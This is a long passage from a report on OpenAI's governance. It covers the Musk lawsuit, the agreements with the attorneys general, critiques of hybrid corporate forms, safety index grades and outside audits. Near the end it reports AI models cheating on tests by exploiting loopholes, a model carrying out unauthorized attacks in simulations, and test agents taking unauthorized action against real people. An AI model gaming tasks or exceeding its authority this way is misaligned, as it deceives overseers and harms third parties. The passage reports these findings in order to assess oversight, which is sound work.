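OpenAI also argued that a donor had no right to bring the case. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's supreme court then let people with a "special interest" in the trust sue, partly because leaving enforcement to one official was impractical. Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor who sets conditions has such an interest. She also held that Musk kept that interest even though most of his money went through donor-advised funds, accounts whose sponsor legally owns the money and normally follows the donor's advice. Other courts need not follow her, but donors can now cite a reasoned ruling if they sue when an attorney general does not.

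The evidence gave Musk a serious case. In September 2017, Altman assured him he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Two months later, Brockman wrote in his private notes, "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". In 2019, OpenAI moved all of its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the for-profit arm. But Musk had also proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, so that Tesla could fund it.

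Musk wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and remove Altman and Brockman, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Reports differ on how much money he sought. The Decoder (2026) put it at $134 billion, SiliconANGLE at up to $180 billion, and Fortune (2026) at $150 billion, which would have gone to a charitable trust. A complete victory would have reversed a restructuring that two attorneys general had agreed not to oppose.

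After a trial of about three weeks, nine jurors took less than two hours on May 18, 2026, to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, as CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. He had three years to bring the trust claim, so it failed if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021. Considerable evidence suggested that he did. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden how much it was moving out of the nonprofit, so he understood what was happening only in 2023.

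The jury was advisory, so the decision was the judge's. She accepted its finding the same day, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, and confirmed her decision in a written order two days later.

Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, including whether Musk's gifts created a trust and whether OpenAI broke it. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, the verdict form first asked whether each claim was filed too late and told jurors to stop if it was. Two law professors testifying for OpenAI, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, said they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, and Coates said it had generated roughly $200 billion for the nonprofit.

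Musk dismissed the verdict as a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. He normally cannot do so while his competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still pending, so on May 19 he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal at once. Mondaq, writing some time after August 10, reported that she had not ruled on the request and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The judge had also sent the whole case to mediation, so a settlement could end it before any higher court considers the trust claim.

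Musk's company xAI competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI's lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Even so, the case made public the 2023 payout terms, the directors' stakes in OpenAI's suppliers and Kolter's account of two delayed releases. None of OpenAI's formal reporting has disclosed as much. Another such case may be hard to bring, though, because OpenAI has raised its money from investors rather than donors since 2019, and other early donors face the same deadline that defeated Musk.

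### Attorneys general as the public's lawyers

An attorney general can enforce a nonprofit's mission without owning shares or having donated. In Delaware, where the OpenAI Foundation is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which Delaware News describes in this case as "all of humanity". In California, a statute on charitable trustees and fundraisers gives the attorney general primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets. It covers charities from other states that operate or hold assets in California, including the Foundation. California also gives its attorney general ten years to bring a case over charitable property, far longer than Musk had to sue.

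Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, after learning that OpenAI planned to restructure. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own investigation for about a year and a half, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

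OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The final version added the Foundation's power to choose directors, a rule that safety decisions consider only the mission, and the safety committee's right to stop a release. Not For Private Gain calls the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, though it still considers the restructuring contrary to the charitable mission.

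This is the clearest case so far of outsiders changing how a hybrid company works. It depended on timing, because OpenAI needed the restructuring to collect half of SoftBank's investment, and a lawsuit from either state could have delayed it for years. The attorneys general have less bargaining power now that the deal is done.

### The Blue Cross alternative

Some critics wanted the attorneys general to go further. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* describes how Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, campaigned for OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to an independent nonprofit. The coalition's precedent was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and eventually gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare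 Foundation.

The two foundations became grantmakers with no role in running the insurer. Their trustees could sell the stock and spend the money without considering the insurer's products, and no one had to choose between patients and stockholders while serving on both boards. By that measure, Blue Cross is a better model than OpenAI, where the Foundation's directors face that kind of conflict. The Blue Cross conversion also settled the price by transferring the charity's value to the foundations, whereas critics still dispute whether 26% of OpenAI was enough.

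But under the Blue Cross model, the charity gives up control of the business. The insurer's customers got richer foundations but an insurer without a charitable duty. The same approach at OpenAI would have left no nonprofit committee able to halt a release. It makes sense if the nonprofit's main purpose is to fund charitable work, but if its main purpose is to restrain a dangerous technology, the arrangement the attorneys general obtained is better, provided it works.

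### What the agreement lets California enforce

The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI includes several terms that help the state check the rest:

- The company must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward the mission (paragraph 17).
- Its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and more often if needed. OpenAI must also supply timely information about its operations (paragraph 18).
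- The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a cut in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California (paragraph 19).
- The attorney general can hire experts to review those transactions and charge the reasonable cost to the Foundation (paragraph 20).
- A state court in San Francisco settles disputes (paragraph 24).

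The notice must contain all material facts. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so it does not start the 21-day period. The expert clause improves on an ordinary company audit because the state chooses the expert, even though the Foundation pays. But the clause covers only transactions that require notice, so the agreement does not require the Foundation to pay for an expert if California wants one to examine how OpenAI supervises its models.

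The agreement has no expiry date, and both sides must consent in writing to end it. It sets no fines. If OpenAI broke a term, the attorney general would have to ask the court to order compliance, or argue that the promise not to oppose the restructuring no longer held. That promise depended on OpenAI having supplied accurate information and omitted nothing material. The attorney general expressly kept all other rights. Members of the public are not parties and have no right under the agreement to sue.

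A deputy general counsel of one of OpenAI's operating companies signed the agreement for the nonprofit. The signatory therefore worked for the group that the nonprofit was promising to supervise, though this may have been a matter of convenience. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Foundation's board now has its own lawyer.

Voters elect the attorneys general of both states, and OpenAI cannot dismiss either, so they are more independent than anyone else who oversees the company. They still face outside pressure. The agreement's opening pages praise OpenAI's contribution to California's economy, and its first commitment is to keep the headquarters there. AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That money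 helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, so an official would be blamed for driving such a company away.

### The first year of compliance

Two groups of critics have reviewed OpenAI's record without access to private documents. Not For Private Gain examined 20 commitments in September 2026, and the *OpenAI Report Card* followed about a year after the restructuring. The table sorts the 20 commitments by what the public can know about them and takes into account Christiano's appointment, which came after the first review.

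| Public evidence | Commitments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI has complied (6) | California headquarters; control through Class N stock; unchanged mission; publication of the OpenAI Charter; safety committee's power to halt releases; second director who serves only on the Foundation's board |
| Grounds for doubt (4) | Only the mission counts in safety decisions; enough staff and resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent company directors; protection of teenagers and others |
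| Nothing public either way (9) | Foundation directors' duties to the mission; charitable assets in California; Foundation approval of major changes; safety committee's contract; its chair's access to company meetings; independent board committees; meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice; training for directors on both boards |
| Not settled (1) | Annual public report |

The largest group is the nine commitments that nobody outside OpenAI can check. Not For Private Gain marks eight of them "presumed compliant", meaning only that no public information contradicts them. Secrecy is normal for some, such as private meetings with a regulator. OpenAI could settle others with a short public statement, for example by naming the members of its board committees.

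No breach of the commitments in either review has been proven. The doubt about safety decisions rests mainly on the Hugging Face break-in, which does not show that directors put profit first. No public evidence shows that any director took part in letting the tests continue. A court would want minutes or messages in which directors weighed revenue against safety, and only the attorneys general can demand them.

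The *Report Card* interprets the agreement as requiring the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly. But Paragraph 13 binds only the company, and only to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs. If the Foundation never asked for staff, the company did not breach that paragraph. An attorney general would then have to pursue the Foundation's directors for breaching their general duty of care to the mission.

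A breach of the independence rule would be hard to prove because the company's board decides whether its own members are independent. Altman is the only director who is an employee, so most directors qualify under a narrow test. But Not For Private Gain counts a majority as entangled with OpenAI's business. Vélez and Vince, for example, run companies that are such large customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website.

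The *Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the word "safely" disappeared from the statement when the company restructured. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's priorities but weak evidence of a breach, because the agreement protects the mission as it stood in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation at the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain found no public change since. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general still described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of the technology.

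OpenAI generally maintains that the structure works as intended, with the Foundation in control of the for-profit company and both sharing the same mission, as Taylor wrote when the restructuring closed. When CalMatters asked in 2025 what safeguards would keep the Foundation independent, OpenAI did not respond.

### The annual report that is due

The first annual report should have been the public's main chance to check all this. OpenAI had not published it by early September 2026, and there is no clear sign that it did so by early December. Whether this is a breach depends on how one reads "at least annually", since the agreement sets no date. OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the calendar year, but the attorney general could reasonably answer that the report was due by October 2026, a year after the restructuring.

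Not For Private Gain lists what the report should contain. Most of the items concern the safety committee and directors' conflicts of interest, but one, about a promise in the OpenAI Charter, would matter to every competitor. The Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, but the company has given little indication of how it regards the promise. Paragraph 4 requires OpenAI to publish the Charter and calls it a description of the principles the company "will use". It is debatable whether a court would enforce the promise itself or only the requirement to publish the Charter.

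The report could also clarify whether the Foundation would have to give up shares under OpenAI's proposal that AI companies give the US government a 5% equity stake. OpenAI hasn't said whose shares it would use. If they came from the Foundation, it would lose about a fifth of its 26% stake, while Microsoft and the other investors would lose nothing. Attorneys general have long been responsible for protecting charitable assets from this kind of bargain, and no donor or customer would be in a good position to object.

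Bonta sued in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and named the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company. The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not its charity statute. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and little else. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If the allegation is right, a year of promised meetings and timely information did not give the state what it needed, and it had to fall back on laws it could use against any company.

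## How hybrid forms compare with other kinds of company

At the end of OpenAI's first year under special commitments, California sued it under laws that apply to any company, so the hybrid form may add less oversight than it appears to. *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap* (Levine-Schnur and Ofir, 2025) goes further, arguing that hybrids inherit the weaknesses of both companies and nonprofits without the strengths of either.

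### The argument that hybrids get the worst of both

The law scholars Levine-Schnur and Ofir argue that generative AI influences what a society takes to be true, because people ask it for legal research, medical advice and help with schoolwork. They call such systems "epistemic infrastructure", meaning institutions that shape how people produce, check and spread knowledge. They add that knowledge is a public good, because one person's use of it does not reduce what is left for others and it is hard to keep to oneself. Societies have therefore relied heavily on nonprofits such as universities, research institutes and libraries to produce and look after knowledge.

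*Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance*, an essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, compares legal forms. For-profit companies grow quickly but may let the quality of knowledge decline, while nonprofits protect their mission but struggle to raise money. A hybrid promises both capital and a mission, but the essay argues that it loses the discipline of both forms. OpenAI's nonprofit lacks the open governance, enforceable limits and commercially independent board of a traditional charity. Its for-profit arm does not answer to shareholders who can insist on their own interests or sell to a hostile bidder. As a result, directors who represent the public have no money or staff behind them, while those closer to investors run the business. The essay's main evidence is Altman's return within five days of his dismissal in 2023.

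| Step in the argument | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Generative AI shapes what people know | Supported as to reach, with more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users; how far users rely on the answers is less clear |
| Knowledge is a public good, so profit is a poor guide for those who produce it | Mostly asserted; a company can easily charge for a chatbot, and newspapers and textbook publishers have long produced knowledge for profit |
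| The nonprofit side lacks accountability | Largely supported, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also serve the company; but California can now enforce some commitments in court |
| The for-profit side escapes market discipline | Partly supported, since OpenAI's stockholders cannot choose directors; but founders' extra votes give Alphabet and Meta similar protection |
| Hybrids face less scrutiny from regulators | Contradicted at OpenAI, where two attorneys general reviewed the restructuring because a charity was involved |

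The claim that hybrid companies escape market discipline is hard to reconcile with the events of 2023, when employees and Microsoft forced OpenAI's board to retreat. A company free of market pressure would not have given in so quickly. Levine-Schnur and Ofir could answer that the wrong kind of pressure survived, since staff and suppliers punish a board that slows growth but have little reason to punish managers for a contract that benefits a director. This version of their argument is stronger, and it fits OpenAI's dealings with companies in which its leaders own shares.

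Some critics of hybrid companies argue that if OpenAI's founding promises were sincere, dropping them was a breach of trust, and if they were not, the nonprofit was a facade from the start. But people can sincerely make a promise and later decide that keeping it is too burdensome. That might still be a breach, but it does not prove that every hybrid must fail. The critics expected the Musk trial to test their theory, but the case was decided on a filing deadline.

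One proposal is for lawmakers to choose between making the nonprofit's limits truly binding and accepting that these are ordinary businesses, to be regulated with competition law, transparency rules and safety requirements. These approaches may not be mutually exclusive, since California holds OpenAI to its agreement and is also suing the company under general law.

The larger gap in the argument is that it compares OpenAI with a university. A university may well be a better home for knowledge, but nobody was proposing to turn OpenAI into one. OpenAI's first plan in 2024 would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business. To show that the hybrid form weakens oversight, the two scholars would have to show that OpenAI would be easier to hold to account without its Foundation, and they do not.

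In an abstract on LexBlog, Andrew Goldblatt of UCLA argues that OpenAI's 2025 structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers". Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for businesses that want to add a public purpose. OpenAI instead used it to make profit legitimate in an organization that already had a mission.

### How a mission wears away

Levine-Schnur and Ofir think the market overwhelmed OpenAI's board. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had already described a slower process, "amoral drift," in which listed companies tend to give up their social commitments over time, even when most shareholders would like to keep them.

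*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains how a company can drift into harmful conduct that most of its shareholders oppose. In an invented example, a company is worth $100 a share if it runs cleanly and $110 if it pollutes, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers $105. Each shareholder would give up $25 a share to prevent the pollution if the choice were theirs alone. But a shareholder with a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome feels responsible for only a ten-thousandth of the harm, so preventing it is worth a quarter of a cent a share to them. Nearly everyone therefore sells for the $5 gain, and the company pollutes against the wishes of most of the people who sold it. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate this and start polluting before any bidder appears. Many also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the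 law requires them to maximize the share price.

Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder can resist drift with a mission clause in the charter, shares with unequal votes, or a board that works like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted versions of these. A bidder who bought every Class A share in Anthropic would still have only 49.9% of the general vote, so the takeover in the example could not happen without the founders.

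The Harvard chapter's main point is that such defenses guard against the wrong threat. AI companies pay scarce engineers partly in shares and have given large stakes to the technology companies that supply their computing. The chapter calls these people and firms "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as any shareholder does and can also cripple the company by leaving. Its main example is OpenAI in 2023, when Microsoft and employees defeated the board while the company's valuation was rising from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year.

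One remedy would be to tie pay to safety, so that staff receive more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if there are accidents. But somebody has to measure safety, and a board that has drifted from the mission could adjust the measure. Staff shares also typically vest over about three years, while some dangers might take decades to appear. The company could also borrow from investors who care about the mission, and use the money to pay staff and suppliers more in cash and less in shares. It would not have to repay one kind of bond if it met its social goals. Another kind would convert into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting everyone else's stake. Finding enough such lenders would be difficult, since OpenAI has had to scale back a funding round even for investors who want a return.

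Recent events support the prediction of drift, but for ordinary companies as well as hybrids. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Two of the four are ordinary companies, so competition is a likelier cause than legal form. A company can also become more cautious, as Anthropic did in November when it decided to delay a training run without waiting for its rivals.

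### Overseers who know less

Weiss also doubts these structures, but for different reasons than Levine-Schnur and Ofir. He calls them "aligned structuring", meaning designs that divide control and profit so that the public interest comes before profit. He examines the theory rather than the records of OpenAI and Anthropic, because two companies are too few to generalize from.

In a summary for the European Corporate Governance Institute, he gives two reasons why a company might release something dangerous. The people in charge may see the danger but put money first, which is a conflict problem, or they may fail to see it, which is a competence problem. Handing control to trustees or a nonprofit board helps with the conflict problem but can worsen the competence problem, because outsiders know less about the product than the founders do. He agrees with the Harvard chapter that whoever supplies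 the money, talent and computing keeps informal power whatever the charter says. He suggests that the structures may work better as advertisements for a company's commitment to safety than as ways to enforce it.

The Hugging Face break-in may be an example of the competence problem he describes, since the early warnings probably never reached OpenAI's safety committee. But the company's staff had those warnings and also missed the danger for weeks, so working close to the product did not solve the problem.

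Levine-Schnur and Ofir would therefore repair a hybrid differently from Weiss. They want the nonprofit board to be further from the business and to have its own constituency, but by Weiss's reasoning, more distance would leave that board less informed. The compromise is a separate board with its own expert staff, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have one.

Weiss also expects these structures to make fundraising and recruiting harder, and he thinks founders may put in less effort if trustees can replace them. He expects these problems to be worst for startups without famous founders. That is consistent with OpenAI's ability to keep raising billions, but it means the success of the two best-known hybrids is weak evidence that a smaller company could copy them.

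### Foundations that own industrial companies

Evidence on whether distance helps or hurts comes mainly from Denmark, where foundations have controlled large companies for generations. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds roughly 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but about three-quarters of the votes, and the Carlsberg Foundation has similar control over the brewer Carlsberg. Their formal position resembles the OpenAI Foundation's. American examples are rare, partly because a 1969 tax law generally stops private foundations from holding more than 20% of a business's voting stock. The OpenAI Foundation avoids that limit because it is a public charity.

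In 2004 the economist Steen Thomsen and his colleague Caspar Rose compared foundation-owned companies with others on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that the foundation-owned companies performed at least as well. In 2018 Thomsen and three co-authors found that Danish companies owned by foundations borrowed less, changed managers less often and survived longer than other companies.

In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Thomsen and the Yale law professor Henry Hansmann examined why some foundation-owned companies did better than others. They studied 113 of them in Denmark from 2003 to 2008 and measured "managerial distance", or how far each structure kept the foundation's board out of running the company. Companies with more distance earned better returns. Hansmann and Thomsen think distance lets foundation directors judge managers as an owner would, without becoming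 managers themselves. The finding is a correlation, and success may instead make it easier for companies to leave their managers alone. Still, it counts against Weiss's worry that distant overseers decide badly, at least where the goal is profit.

OpenAI looks poor by this standard, because most of its Foundation's board members also direct the company. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the company. But the research also suggests that foundation-owned companies do best when foundation directors feel like owners, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that trustees on one-year terms are unlikely to feel that way.

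Novo Nordisk is also an example of a foundation prevailing over its company's board. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation wanted a faster and more thorough change of directors than the board did. The chairman and six other directors left, and the Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as company chairman. Staff did not revolt as OpenAI's did in 2023, but the Foundation was trying to restore a struggling business, so its aims matched the employees' financial interests. Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, now chairs both boards, which reduces the distance between foundation and company that Hansmann and Thomsen found helpful.

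That agreement between mission and business is the main reason to be careful about applying the Danish results to AI. The Novo Nordisk Foundation exists partly to provide a stable basis for the company, and the company's profits pay for its grants to science. OpenAI's Foundation, however, may have to ask its company to give up profit. The Danish studies measure returns, borrowing and survival, not whether a foundation ever stopped a profitable but dangerous product. A brewer can also pay for growth out of its earnings, whereas OpenAI is losing money and depends on outside investors. Danish foundations of this kind also answer to a dedicated government supervisor.

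### What the safety grades show

The Future of Life Institute provides the most direct comparison of AI companies by legal form. For its July 2026 index, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the six area scores, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

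| Company | Legal form | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Governance grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hybrid | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | B |
| OpenAI | Hybrid | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | C |
| Google DeepMind | Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | C- |
| Meta | Ordinary | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | D+ |
| Z.ai | Ordinary | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) | D- |
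| xAI | Ordinary | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | F |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | F |
| Mistral | Ordinary | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | F |

The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The two hybrids lead in both editions. If the order were random, they would have a 1 in 36 chance of taking the top two places. The ranking is evidence against the claim that hybrids are worse than ordinary companies, but it does not show that the hybrid form made them better.

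Part of the result is circular, because the experts considered each company's legal structure. But legal structure is one of four indicators in the governance area, and leaving out that area barely changes the ranking. Averaging the letter grades in the other five areas gives Anthropic about 2.5, OpenAI 2.1 and Google DeepMind 2.0. OpenAI scores closer to Google DeepMind than to Anthropic, and the ordinary companies differ from one another more than the hybrids differ from Google DeepMind.

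The influence of the founders is harder to account for. People who worried about AI set up Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, and that worry probably explains both its unusual trust and its detailed safety policies. With only two hybrids, no statistical method can separate the effect of the trust from the effect of the people who wanted it. Google DeepMind provides a partial test because its founders also worried about AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had spent years seeking more legal independence from Google without success. Google DeepMind ranks just behind OpenAI without a hybrid structure, which suggests that attitudes and money matter a good deal. Changes in scores over time do not help much either. xAI's score fell by almost half between the two editions, but the company had given up its benefit corporation status long before the first.

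The index also tends to give a company that publishes careful documents a better score than one that takes the same care in private, because the institute cannot check most of what companies say about themselves. The index's evidence ends a month before the Hugging Face break-in, which might have lowered OpenAI's grade.

Comparing how models behave gives a similar but less consistent picture. In December 2026 the safety startup Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. On cheating, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated 0.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 models did best at resisting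 instructions that attackers hide in documents. Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, chairs OpenAI's safety committee. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings, but its ranking of an OpenAI model as the least likely to cheat would be more convincing if Kolter didn't hold that role.

### Requiring a safety committee at every AI startup

The clearest effect of legal form is on who can stop a model release. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop one without the executives' agreement. One of its reviewers noted that Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases, and another found no oversight body in xAI's framework. At OpenAI, leaders can overrule the internal Safety Advisory Group, but the Foundation's committee can still stop a release.

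In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and concluded that the companies' unusual structures create conflicts of their own. They ask whether founders who write grand public purposes into their charters neglect ordinary good governance as a result. They propose amending corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board.

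This would change ordinary companies most, since OpenAI already has such a committee and Anthropic's board has one for safety and risk. It would also end the competitive disadvantage of having one. But a rule for startups would need a careful definition to cover Google and Meta, which are decades old, and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. A committee is also only as independent as the people who choose its members. At xAI, SpaceX's board would choose them, and Musk has the most say over who sits on that board. OpenAI's experience suggests that the law should also give the committee its own staff and a right to be told about incidents.

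### A public model in Switzerland

Levine-Schnur and Ofir offer Apertus, a language model, as an example of a better institution. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it as public infrastructure in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, from more than 1,000 languages, and published the model, the training methods and enough detail for others to reconstruct the training data.

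Apertus does well on several tests of independent oversight. The Swiss government appoints the board that supervises the two universities behind it, parliament votes on their budget, and no investor has a share of the profits. Outside researchers can study the model without asking permission. But the universities have far less control over the model once it is public, because nobody can recall downloaded copies or halt their use.

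Apertus is funded by a small budget of Swiss public research money. The Swiss AI Initiative, the research program behind it, has described its computing allowance as about 20 million hours of graphics-chip time a year, worth about $40 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, more than 300 times that amount. Apertus was well behind the best commercial models when it came out, as one would expect from that budget.

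A public model of this size can serve languages and public services that companies neglect, and researchers can fully inspect it. It could replace ChatGPT for its users only if governments spent on the same scale as the companies. Until then, most people will keep using models whose owners have investors.

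## Outside audits and access to information

Researchers can examine Apertus in full because its developers published it. Outsiders see only what OpenAI and Anthropic choose to show them of ChatGPT and Claude, and the companies' official overseers often see little more. OpenAI's safety committee depends on managers to report problems, and Anthropic can refuse some of its trustees' requests. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little beyond public information. An overseer who has only the company's account cannot tell when that account is wrong because managers left something out or never noticed it.

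In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe an audit in which independent experts check a company's safety claims against non-public information and compare its practices with accepted standards. They found that no leading AI company was being audited this way in full at the end of 2025, though a few reviews had reached the lowest level they would accept.

### What each level of access can show

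Auditors can test the public product most easily, but they learn the least from it. The table compares it with three deeper levels of access, whose durations and costs are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Access | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the current version answers the tester's questions | What the model can do without its safeguards; whether other users get the same version | Price of an account |
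| Several versions of a model, with safeguards switched off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Whether staff follow written policies; anything the company conceals | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 |
| Test logs, decision records, past incidents and staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of results; whether a release followed the company's own rules | Problems in systems the auditors did not sample; a long-running cover-up | Months; $1 million or more |
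| Everything, continuously, for years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | The most sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 the last level was not yet feasible, and the researchers thought it might become so in 2027 with enough investment.

An overseer needs test results with a model's safeguards both on and off, because a dangerous model behind good filters calls for different precautions from a harmless one. Tests with the safeguards on show what an ordinary user can get from the model, while tests with them off show what it can do, which matters if someone steals it or gets around its filters.

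Even a thorough test of one model can mislead an auditor about the company. A developer runs many models, including research versions and tools for its own staff, and the auditor may see only the best-behaved ones. For example, tests of ChatGPT would have missed the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Someone reading the records of OpenAI's internal hacking tests might have found the problem.

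Audit results also go out of date when a company changes a filter or the hidden instructions it gives a model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an auditor's conclusions to expire automatically after any important change.

### How a government institute tests models

The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. It has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, far more than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By the time AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had studied more than 30 advanced systems. Taxpayers fund it, and no AI company can dismiss its staff.

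The European Commission can demand access to a model under EU law, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on companies' agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. AISI uses the same word for its work with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it also has agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It needs no permission to test models that anyone can download, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

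Companies have practical reasons to cooperate, such as learning of security flaws from testers rather than attackers. In 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two flaws that could have let an attacker take control of that computer.

AISI publishes results on its own website, and Brundage and colleagues credit it with sharing more than other government testers. They also note that contracts between AI companies and evaluators rarely become public, so outsiders usually cannot tell who has final say over a report. AISI does publish unflattering findings, such as its September 2026 report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Outsiders cannot see what it withholds, though some secrecy is reasonable because details can help attackers or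 spoil later tests.

In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do, but not of what a ChatGPT user could make them do or how carefully OpenAI handles them internally.

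Some of AISI's work does look inside companies. It has tested the monitoring systems they use on their own models. But outside testers can also cause accidents. In 2026, during one of AISI's routine hacking tests, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI disclosed the incident and has since tightened its security. Giving more testers access to models without safeguards would create more places where such an accident could happen.

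### Private evaluators

Private organizations, mostly nonprofits, do similar work on a smaller scale. Brundage and colleagues put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which specializes in tests for deception, at 15 to 20. They estimate that only a few hundred people do this work full time, including those at the government institutes. Charitable donors and the AI companies pay for most of the private work.

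Each evaluator negotiates its own confidential contract with the company, which can influence what the evaluator tests, when it tests, and what it publishes. Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks for testing and sometimes get only days. Some companies mention outside testing in their safety reports without naming the testers.

Even an evaluator that takes no fee depends on the company's goodwill for access to the next model. In its report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, a condition that applied to none of the other reports on its website. METR had better terms when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025. It read the unredacted version and could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. A company gives up little under these terms, since the evaluator keeps the redacted material confidential and only vouches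 that the company is not hiding bad news.

### Six days inside OpenAI

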